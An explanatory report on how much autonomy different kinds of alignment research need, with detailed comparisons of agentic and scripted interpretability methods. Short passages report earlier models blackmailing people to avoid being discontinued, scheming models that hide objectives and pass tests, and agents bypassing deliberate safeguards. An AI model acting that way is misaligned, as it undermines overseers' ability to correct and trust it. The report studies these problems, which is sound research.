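# Which kinds of alignment research need agentic AI

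## What alignment research consists of, and what makes an AI agentic

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and of checking whether they do. It is needed because a large language model's behaviour comes from training, first on huge amounts of text and then on examples and rewards, rather than from rules written line by line. Training can leave a model with habits that nobody wanted. Models deceive users, flatter them (sycophancy), or comply with a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model drops its own rules. The larger worry is that a more capable model could scheme, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. Such a model could behave well in every test and do great harm once people rely on it.

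The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that human researchers are slow and scarce, and that there may be a lot of alignment research to do in little time. AI companies are also automating AI development, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues for automating alignment research too because safety work has to keep pace.

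### The kinds of work

Interpretability researchers try to explain what goes on inside a model by finding which of its parts produce which behaviour. One of Carlsmith's examples is the work of Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced the internal circuits behind several odd behaviours. In one case, the model worked backward to a false answer, and its written-out reasoning was not how it had got there. The researchers then intervened on the internal features involved to check that they caused the behaviour.

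An auditor searches a particular model for aims that its developers do not know about. Marks and colleagues (2025), also on Carlsmith's list, examined whether different auditing techniques could detect hidden objectives in language models. Designing evaluations is a separate job, which consists of building the tests. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. MASK, for instance, is a public benchmark for deception.

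Alignment research also includes engineering work, such as writing code, running experiments, and finding training methods that remove a fault without damaging the rest of the model. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives an example in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In tests, earlier models readily blackmailed people to avoid being discontinued. To deal with misbehaviour of this sort, his colleagues made example conversations, prompts for reinforcement learning (training by reward), and synthetic data for the model that assigns the rewards. By his account, the measured rate was essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

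Some alignment research is closer to mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) tried to formalise how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims one has neither proved nor refuted, a problem known as logical uncertainty. Choosing the right definitions for such a theory takes judgement, but once they are fixed, other people can check the proofs.

Conceptual critique falls under what Carlsmith calls "conceptual research", which is work that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle when people need to evaluate it, so they have to judge it by thinking about it. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) did work of this kind when they analysed how training for one aim might produce a model that internally optimises for a different one. Conceptual questions can later become empirical, though. Carlsmith points out that hypotheses from early, purely theoretical discussions of deceptive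 models are now testable, because models capable enough to test them on now exist.

Finally, somebody has to decide from all the evidence whether a system is safe enough to use. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next AI system is not scheming. An early version might rest on many experiments in which the model behaved well across many settings, along with some evidence from its internals. The hard part is judging how much these results together show about the system's safety.

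AI systems already do a good deal of the work. According to Leike, by January 2026 Claude wrote almost all of his team's research code, ran standard jobs such as evaluations and simple training runs mostly on its own, and did most of the reading of model transcripts. This is an insider's account of one company, and it includes no measurements. Nine months later, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) described agents that could attempt long research projects from beginning to end, but it still found the best results when agents worked with human researchers. People mattered most in coming up with ideas. The paper studied the human role only in benchmark creation, so the division of work between people and agents may differ in other kinds of research.

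### From a single answer to an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Someone types a question, the model answers, and the process ends. If the answer contains a mistake, the model doesn't correct it unless a person notices and asks again.

A developer can turn the same model into an agent by wrapping an ordinary program around it. The program gives the model a goal, a description of the tools it may use (such as a search engine or a machine for running code), and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model outputs an instruction to use one of the tools. The program carries it out, adds the result to the record, and passes the record back to the model, which produces the next instruction. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the budget runs out. The model itself is unchanged, but its outputs now have effects, and it receives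 the results as inputs.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents out of Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent works on one fault, such as deception. It searches the literature, proposes a training method, trains a target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and tries to raise the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 could list ways to reduce deception in response to a single question, but the agent also tries a suggestion and uses the score to help choose what to try next.

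An agent is an AI system that chooses its own sequence of actions towards a goal and adjusts them to what it observes. A bounded tool answers a defined request or fills in fixed steps, and then stops. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a useful test for telling them apart from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*: a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on what its designer knew rather than on what it perceives and learns for itself. In practice, when something happens that the designer did not foresee, an agent changes its plan, while a bounded tool fails or carries on regardless.

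Running time is a poor guide to whether an AI is agentic. Suppose a script gives a model a hundred thousand transcripts, one at a time, asks whether the assistant lied in each, and counts the answers. It may run for a week, but it is a bounded tool because no answer affects what it does next. An agent that gets a crashed experiment running again may need only ten minutes, during which it might read the error message, try a repair, see it fail and try another. This is persistent goal pursuit, which means holding one aim over many steps and finding ways around obstacles without new instructions, even if the aim comes entirely from a person.

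### Agency, skill and breadth

The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig in 1995, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. A 2023 definition from Shavit and colleagues requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. This is much closer to what a research agent does.

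Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own answer is to stop looking for a dividing line and to rate systems from 0 to 5 on four separate dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much a system can affect its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter: a program that recommends trades has less of it than one that executes them. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals a system can juggle and put in order. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They rate four systems:

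| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car has the highest autonomy of the four systems, but it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 has the lowest autonomy and covers far more subjects. The two language models have the same breadth but differ on everything else. These systems are now old, and the ratings are the two researchers' own judgements rather than measurements. The researchers note that the field has no standard measure of autonomy. The table does show that a system can have a lot of agency and little breadth, or the reverse.

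Agency is harder to separate from intelligence. None of the four dimensions is intelligence itself, and a model that proves a hard theorem in a single answer shows plenty of skill but hardly any agency. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel tie goal complexity to capability, and they must be right to, because a weak model run in a loop is an agent but fails at any task with many steps. Pursuing a goal over many steps requires skill, but skill alone doesn't make a model do it.

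According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, tools increase what a model can affect, added reasoning raises both its autonomy and the complexity of the goals it can handle, and memory lets it maintain a plan over time. Developers can add or withhold much of this for the same model, so autonomy depends on the deployment as much as on the model. A coarse scale is enough for sorting research tasks, from level 0, where the model gives a single answer, to level 4, where it picks the questions.

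More autonomy also has a drawback. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that a system can gain autonomy only if people direct or oversee it less often or less strongly. An agent is useful because it can get around obstacles, but an obstacle may be either a bug in the code or a safeguard that somebody put there on purpose.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Research tasks also differ in how well people can check the results. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, place these tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answers, as with proving a mathematical result. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria for success. *Benchmarking Real Work* describes two ways this can happen. The goal may be unclear, or it may be clear but hard to tell whether it has been met.

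Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Nobody can write down exact rules for whether a photograph contains a bus, yet people can tell at a glance. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement of it is also systematically flawed. Their examples include deciding how much an experiment on a model organism (a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it) reveals about whether the next, more capable system is scheming. Several reviewers can find the same wrong answer convincing because their judgement is flawed in the same way.

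In most sciences, real-world results eventually correct such errors. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the same institute, uses a comparison to medicine to explain why this may not happen in alignment. The most direct test of a new drug is to give it to patients, but a failure could kill the patient. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a body. Capabilities researchers can usually find a test that is reasonably safe and direct, because a bad research idea eventually leads to a poor benchmark score. The direct test for alignment would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and see what happens, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, and how to interpret that evidence is itself a fuzzy question.

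Few real tasks are entirely crisp. Even a search for bad behaviour in a model, which can look like plain engineering, involves the choices that Bowkis and colleagues list: which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read a given transcript, and how to present the results. An agent that runs the whole search makes all of these choices, whereas a person who uses a bounded tool for one step at a time keeps most of them but works more slowly.

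Whether people can check a result is separate from whether an AI must pursue a goal to get it. A proof is easy to check, and a request for one can end with a single answer. The results of a search for a training method that lowers a deception score are also fairly easy to check, as long as people trust the score, but Chen and colleagues gave that search to an agent. An answer to a request for the strongest objection to a safety argument is hard to check, but a bounded tool can provide one. A research programme in which each finding determines what to study next is also hard to check, and it seems to require an AI that keeps pursuing a goal.

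For each kind of alignment research, one can ask whether the result depends on persistent goal pursuit or whether people use agents because they are faster and more convenient. A second question is whether the work that does depend on it is what matters most for safety. If bounded tools are enough for the most important parts, developers can complete those parts before they have to trust any agent very far. If not, people will rely on agents for much of the evidence that the next agents are safe.

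## How to tell how much autonomy a research task needs

When an agent completes a research project, the level of autonomy used is how much the team gave it, and the level needed is the least that would have produced the same result. The two can differ widely, since a team may hand over a whole project for convenience when a script and a few human decisions would have done as well. Anyone deciding how far to trust an AI with a piece of alignment research needs to know the level needed, but published accounts usually include only the level used.

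### A scale from 0 to 4

The scale in this table was created for this report. It ranks work by which decisions the model makes, and nobody has tested whether different raters would agree on the levels.

| Level | What the model decides | Research example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: single answer | The content of one reply | A researcher asks for reasons why a low deception score might be misleading |
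| 1: fixed pipeline | The content of each reply, in steps that a person laid down | A script puts 1,000 test questions to a model, and a second model grades the answers |
| 2: next step | What to try next, within a set question and budget | A researcher asks which wording makes a model flatter its users and allows 50 test conversations. The AI picks each wording after reading the earlier replies |
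| 3: whole project | Methods, experiments and when to stop, towards a set target | The agents that Chen and colleagues built look for training methods that raise safety scores |
| 4: the questions | Which problems to study | An AI concludes that flattery matters less than another fault and moves the budget there |

Bounded tools are at levels 0 and 1, and agents start at level 2.

Rating single tasks makes more sense than rating whole projects. The team behind the language model described in *ZGCM-1* (2026) did this for its own work. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task on a five-level rubric, and the team then agreed on a level for each. Running experiments was rated level 4, while designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm was rated level 2, which means that the AI carries out workflows that people have specified. A single rating for the project would have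 hidden this difference, though the ratings are one team's opinions of its own work.

Other published scales use similar numbers for different things. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by what the user still has to do. From level 1 to level 5, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and an observer who can only switch the agent off. In their example, one model has the same tools at every level and gets the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1, the user decides to look for reports and the agent suggests search terms. At level 4, the agent does the research itself and stops only for things like a missing password or a final approval. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision.

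Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy levels, A.0 to A.5, from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. At A.3, a system does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions. At A.5, it does everything without oversight. They put the choice of goals on a separate scale for goal complexity, whose top level is for an agent that can generate its own goals without limit. An AI that picks its own research questions would therefore stand out more on that scale than on the autonomy scale.

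A fixed pipeline, such as a script that grades 1,000 answers overnight, needs no user, so it has a lot of autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition. They say much the same of a program that does calculations in the background all day. But the grading script is only at level 1 on the 0 to 4 scale, because a person decided everything it would run before it started. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also has levels 0 to 4, but its levels depend largely on who checks the work, and a multi-step pipeline whose results people verify is at level 2. Because the scales differ, a level number from one paper means little in another without its definition.

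### Listing the decisions

To estimate the level a task needs, a researcher can go through four steps:

1. List the decisions in the task, including small ones such as which runs to discard.
2. Mark the decisions that depend on earlier results.
3. Estimate how quickly a person could make them.
4. Work out how anyone will check the outcome.

In the flattery example, the researcher can decide before the work begins what counts as flattery, how often to repeat each test, and which replies to exclude. Only the choice of wordings and when to stop depend on what the model has said so far. If the researcher is willing to try 50 wordings from a list, they can make those two decisions in advance too, and the whole task fits in a fixed pipeline.

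Writing a plan in advance doesn't work when each step depends on the result of the last. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains why in a comment on the essay *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. He imagines trying to "unroll" the reasoning of someone who does biological experiments into such a plan. The plan has to include a next step for every possible result, so it becomes a decision tree that quickly grows too large to write down.

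Suppose a project has ten experiments in a row with three possible outcomes each, and the right choice of experiment depends on all the outcomes so far. The plan needs one decision for the first experiment, three for the second, nine for the third, and so on:

$$1 + 3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^9 = \frac{3^{10}-1}{2} = 29{,}524$$

A researcher who waits for each result before choosing the next experiment makes ten decisions. Writing the full plan in advance would take 492 hours at one minute per decision, or about twelve working weeks, and the project would use only ten of its entries.

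Soares adds that the plan would be hard to write as well as long, because a surprising result often forces a researcher to think about the problem in new terms. Whoever writes the plan would have to do this thinking for thousands of results that never happen. He describes a reasoner as a way to compress the plan into an instruction to "do some science and digest the actual results".

Other commenters object that simpler things can compress a plan too. Chess players have short rules, such as capturing towards the centre, that apply to a huge number of positions. The commenters disagree about how well a beginner could play from a list of such rules, but some research tasks have a rule that works perfectly. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many examples of lying in the training data, up to 1,024, it takes before a model starts to lie. Each experiment has two outcomes, so a plan for ten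 experiments in a row is a tree with 1,023 decisions. The researcher can replace the whole tree with the rule of always testing the midpoint of the remaining range, assuming that more examples never stop the lying once it starts. A script can follow this rule, so the task stays at level 1 even though each step depends on the one before. A task needs an adaptive decision-maker only when nobody can write the rule beforehand.

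### Why ten decisions don't require an agent

A person can make these decisions, though. If each of the ten experiments takes a day, a researcher can read the result in the morning, ask a model for suggestions, choose one and start the next run. At 20 minutes per decision, this takes 3 hours and 20 minutes of the researcher's time over two working weeks. An agent could make the same ten choices and save time by working through nights and weekends, but the project doesn't strictly require one.

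A research task needs more autonomy when it involves more decisions and leaves less time for each. Running 5,000 one-minute experiments takes about three and a half days of computing. If a person spends two minutes on a decision for each experiment, the decisions alone take over four working weeks. People could still make them all, but few teams would. The level of autonomy needed therefore depends on the budget and deadline.

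*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a policy report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. This delay gives companies a strong reason to let agents make more decisions, whether or not the agents decide better than people do. Human involvement may also make some decisions worse. Feng and colleagues mention information too complex for users to follow, in which case users could introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

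Soares would not be reassured by a person who chooses each step from an AI's suggestions. He considers an oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, and lists what it could return when someone asks for a plan in a complicated world:

- it finds no plan
- it runs out of memory or time
- it proposes a plan that involves running another reasoner
- it asks for observations as they come in and returns one action at a time

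Soares expects the actions an oracle suggests to be hard to understand by default, so people would have to trust the oracle as much as they would an agent. This is a good objection when someone approves whatever the AI suggests, but it is much weaker when the researcher can explain why the next experiment is worth running, as is normal in a ten-step project. Soares is also discussing far more ambitious tasks, as part of a wider argument that hard research leads an AI to develop goals. A rough check on who is choosing the next step is to record how often the researcher picks something other than the model's first suggestion. If this never happens, the AI is in effect choosing, and the work is at level 2 even if its designers describe it differently.

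How people check the outcome mainly affects how much autonomy they can give an agent. In the flattery example, the reliability of the conclusion depends on the choices made along the way. If an agent ran 50 conversations and discarded 30 that didn't fit, the researcher needs to know. Someone has to go through the agent's record to find those choices, which wouldn't be necessary if the researcher had made them.

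### Comparing an agent with something simpler

An agent's success shows that its level of autonomy was enough, but not that a lower level would have failed, because nobody tried one. In the discussion that Soares took part in, the AI researcher Richard Ngo concedes that highly agentic systems will do tasks better, but says they are "not necessary to complete the task very well". Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters without being agentic in this sense. People may need a lot of drive to do good science, but it doesn't follow that a program does.

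Researchers can find out how much autonomy a task needs by also giving it to a less autonomous setup with the same resources. For the flattery question, an agent could pick 50 wordings one at a time in one version. In another, the same model could write all 50 at once for a script to test. In a third, a person could pick each wording from the model's suggestions. All three should have the same deadline, amount of computing and hours of human work, including the time people spend supervising the agent and checking its work. Otherwise the test will understate how much human work the agent needs. A fair test also repeats each version several times, because one of them might find a good wording by luck.

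If the script does as well as the agent, the task needs level 1 at most. If the script does worse, the task may need an agent, or the researchers may have written a poor script. A success at a low level is therefore stronger evidence about the level needed than a failure is. The level a task needs can fall over time, since a better model may give in one answer what an older one found only after many attempts.

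Feng and colleagues propose a related test called an assisted evaluation. An agent first tries a task alone. If its success rate is below a set threshold, a user helps a little in the next round, then more in each later round, until the agent reaches the threshold. This finds the least human help the agent needs to succeed, and therefore the most autonomy it can handle. To find the least autonomy the task needs, researchers would have to reverse the procedure, starting with a bounded tool and a person who makes the decisions, and handing over decisions only if this falls short.

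### What the laboratories report

The figures AI companies publish measure the level of autonomy used. Anthropic released the most detailed figures in September 2026, in its R&D Automation Index. The index uses a rubric from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI, which split the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. At level 3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5, where the AI works on its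 own.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did the work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels.

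Anthropic reported on itself and used its own model as the rater. Epoch AI calls even its own ratings with this rubric "quite subjective". Anthropic's earlier self-reports also give some reason for caution. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a February risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Work records avoid some of these problems, but they may not show who actually made a decision. An outside check may become possible. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give evaluators from other organisations access comparable to that of its employees.

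The 26% also covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, of which safety may be a small part. According to company figures reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. Safety research usually needs less computing power than training large models, so its share of people's time may be larger. Either way, the index does not show the level of autonomy in alignment research specifically.

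Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This measures the volume of agent work, not its autonomy, because many short, closely directed jobs can add up to as many workdays as one long independent project. People still have to step in when the agents get stuck. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

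Anthropic's later figure, that Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's merged code by November, has a similar limitation, because a model can write code in single answers to a person who makes every other decision. Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, such as safety assessments, to AI. The definition of "leads" does not support this, because a person still approves the results, and they write elsewhere in their report that people keep control of the consequential decisions. They also cite an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction. This is level 3 on the 0 to 4 scale, but only a comparison with a less autonomous version could show whether the project needed that much autonomy.

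## Interpretability: explaining what goes on inside a model

Researchers have given much the same interpretability job, explaining what the parts of a model do, to fixed scripts, to models that answer in one step, and to agents. This has let several teams compare agents with less autonomous setups. As a model processes a text or an image, it computes a very large set of numbers called activations. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers. If a neuron's activation is high whenever a text mentions food and low otherwise, "food" is a good label for it.

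### Labelling neurons with a fixed pipeline

Researchers used to label neurons by hand, which takes far too long for a large model. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 do the work instead. They labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older model, with a script that repeats three steps. InfoQ (2023) describes them:

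1. **Explain.** GPT-4 sees pieces of text with the neuron's activations and writes a short label, such as "phrases related to community".
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 uses only the label to predict the neuron's activation on each word of a text.
3. **Score.** The script compares the predictions with the real activations.

The score is essentially the correlation between the two sets of numbers. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together, and about 0 if the label is no help. Suppose the text is "the local community garden", the real activations $a$ are 0, 0, 10 and 2, and GPT-4's predictions $s$ are 0, 2, 10 and 0. Both sets have a mean of 3, so the score is:

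$$r = \frac{\sum (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum (a_i - \bar a)^2 \sum (s_i - \bar s)^2}} = \frac{64}{68} \approx 0.94$$

Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's summary of the study. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a university course page, adds that scores fell steeply when the model under study was larger. A high score shows only that the label fits the kind of text in the test, and the neuron might do something else on unusual text.

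These scores are out of date, but researchers still use the pipeline. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical version with the same steps. The main change is that researchers now label "features" instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To get these features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as many more features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

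The pipeline is at level 1 because a person set every step. The OpenAI team also tried having GPT-4 suggest counterexamples to its label and then revise the label after seeing the neuron's activations on them, which raised the scores. This version is slightly closer to an agent because GPT-4 chose the test texts, but the order of the steps was still fixed.

### Finding circuits by algorithm

A label describes one part of a model in isolation. To explain how a model does something, researchers look for a circuit, which is a small set of connected parts that produces a particular behaviour. One such behaviour is that GPT-2 picks a number above 17 when it continues the sentence "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents ACDC, an algorithm that finds such circuits without a language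 model making any decisions.

People first choose the behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out, a matching set that doesn't, and how finely to divide the model into parts. ACDC then starts at the model's output and works backwards through the connections between parts. At each connection, it swaps the signal for the one that the model produces on a matching prompt without the behaviour. It then measures how much the model's predictions change. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the circuit so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ the same circuit without the connection. ACDC deletes the connection if

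$$D(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and $\tau$ is a threshold that a person sets. In the example with years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

Each test depends on what ACDC has deleted so far, but it makes every choice by this one rule, so the task stays at level 1, like the search for a midpoint described earlier. The choices that need judgement come before and after the search. Conmy and colleagues say that ACDC is not robust and fails at some settings. On two tiny models whose circuits they already knew, it did poorly when they replaced signals with ones from other prompts, but found the circuits perfectly when they used zeros instead. Someone studying an unknown circuit wouldn't know which setting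 to trust. ACDC also doesn't explain what any part of the circuit is for, so a person has to work that out.

### Agents that run their own experiments

It is hard to check an agent's explanation of a real neuron because the correct explanation isn't known. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using over 2,000 small functions built to have known behaviour. One of them gives a high value to words about road transport. GPT-4 could run a function on any inputs before describing it. It first tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" scored high. After testing bicycles, airplanes, buses and boats, it correctly concluded that the function picks out ground vehicles. GPT-4 used an average of 4.1 rounds of tests per function, without human intervention.

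The team compared this agent with the same model describing ten fixed examples. A second model used each description to pick the right example out of three, so random guessing would score about 0.33.

| Type of function | Agent alone | Fixed examples | Fixed examples, then agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks out a topic | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Maps facts, such as countries to capitals | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

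The comparison on topics favours the fixed examples, because people had included two relevant words among the ten. The agent had to find such words itself, and it tended to start with common ones like "apple", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids. Once the agent had the examples, running further tests didn't help on topics but did help on facts, perhaps because some of the fact functions have exceptions, such as returning "undefined" for countries in one region. Even the best agent failed to describe 48% of all the functions adequately.

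*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to real image models. Its agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. MAIA often starts with the 15 images that activate a neuron most, then generates or edits images to test its hypotheses about what the neuron responds to. If the images contain bow ties, it might check whether a bow tie on a dog activates the neuron as much as one on a child.

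On artificial neurons whose correct labels were known, human judges preferred MAIA's labels to those of human experts 53% of the time, and to those of MILAN, an older program that labels a fixed set of images in one pass, 73% of the time. The 73% doesn't show how much MAIA's experiments helped, because MAIA also runs on a different model from MILAN.

Another test used a dog classifier that had partly learned to recognise backgrounds, because each breed nearly always appeared against the same kind of background in its training images. The task was to pick, from 50 neurons, those that responded to the dogs. When the backgrounds changed, a classifier that used MAIA's choices was right 83.7% of the time. Choices based on fixed images gave 69.0% when GPT-4V did the labelling and 78.6% with the original MILAN, while using all 50 neurons gave 77.9%. GPT-4V, the model behind MAIA, therefore did much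 better when it could experiment, though this was one dataset and one small classifier.

Later systems mostly keep MAIA's design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor called SAIA, which can use newer models and, in its code, reuse results from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA itself, with an instruction to conclude after 25 rounds.

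*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent for language models that starts with four rival explanations of a feature. For each one, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature, checks whether it does, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. The paper compares the agent with the one-pass method of Neuronpedia, a website of automatic feature labels, using GPT-5 for both. The test covered ten features from each of four layers in three models.

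The agent's labels were much better than the one-pass labels for writing new text that activates the feature. They scored 0.59 on average across the twelve layers, against 0.30 for the one-pass labels, and in one layer they scored 0.67 against 0.12. The improvement was much smaller for predicting activations on existing text, from 0.64 to 0.71. The agent also writes text to activate the feature as part of its loop, so the first measure suits it particularly well.

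*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports similar gains for InterpAgent, but its evidence is weaker. The agent revises a one-pass label up to four times and tests each version on 24 prompts. The original and the revisions are then ranked on seven measures. A revised label came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if the original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance, so these figures don't show that revising the labels improved them.

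In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used a Claude Opus 4.1 agent to explain what each part of a circuit does, a job that ACDC leaves to people. A person chose the task and supplied the circuit. For each part, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its hypotheses, using an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls. In a simpler version, a script ran a standard set of experiments in advance, and the same model explained the results in one pass.

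The agent and the one-pass version matched the published explanations about equally well on six tasks. Haklay and colleagues also checked each version's groupings of the parts by testing whether parts in the same group could replace each other. On this measure, the agent had the higher average on two of five tasks and the one-pass version on three, but most of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

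Memory may have helped both versions. Claude could list the parts of one of the six circuits, and their published roles, without any experiments being run. To test whether Claude was using the experimental results, the researchers mixed them with shuffled data. Performance fell sharply once the shuffled data made up more than 70% of the mix, so Claude wasn't working from memory alone. Still, an agent has little room to show an advantage if the model can guess the answer. The score also doesn't measure how well each version investigated, as Haklay and colleagues point out, and only the agent could test its ideas on new prompts.

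### How explanations go wrong

Some labels sound right but don't predict what a feature does. In one example from Han and colleagues, the one-pass method labelled a feature as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". Their agent tried "won't" and "don't", but the feature responded only to the ending of "can't". Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe a feature whose first label was about knowledge of technology, although it activated on informal French.

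An agent can run enough tests and still misread the results. One of the FIND functions returns 9.7 for low numbers and 0.7 for high ones, and switches between them near 5.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, which was more than enough to find the switch, but wrote that it happens between −6 and 0. Its description predicts 0.7 at 3, where the function returns about 9.7. A simple script that compared the description with the data would have caught the error.

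Confirmation bias is harder to catch. If an agent suspects that a neuron detects bow ties, it can generate ten pictures of bow ties, see ten high activations and stop. The neuron might respond to any kind of collar, but the agent's data would not show this. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples. To reduce the problem, they let MAIA ask a copy of GPT-4V that had not seen the earlier experiments to describe the images. Their evaluation also pooled the test images suggested by all the labelling methods. If one method labelled a neuron "trains" and another found that it also responded to dogs, the dog pictures would count against the incomplete label.

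Human explanations can have the same faults. Researchers had described one part of a circuit as always attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous word in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagrees with a published explanation may therefore be right.

### Models that read activations

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, the researchers gave one of these oracles activations from a model that had learned to hint at the word "tree" without ever saying it. The oracle identified both the word and what the model was trying to do. Oracles trained on more varied tasks did better.

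A person asks the question and the oracle answers in a single call, so this is level 0. The oracle learned to interpret activations during training, so it runs no experiments when someone uses it and leaves no record of tests that a person could check.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a further problem. An oracle may reconstruct the text that the other model was reading and answer from that. In the secret-word example, the reconstructed text could contain enough hints for the oracle to guess "tree" without finding the word itself in the activations. One safeguard is to give an ordinary model the text and ask it the same question. If the ordinary model does just as well, the oracle's answer is not good evidence about the other model's internals.

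### Where adaptive choice matters

The table shows how much each system decided for itself.

| System | Who picks the next experiment | Length of a run | What people do | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron labelling (2023) | Script | Three steps per neuron | Design the steps | 1 |
| ACDC (2023) | Fixed rule | One test per connection | Choose the behaviour, prompts and threshold, then interpret the circuit | 1 |
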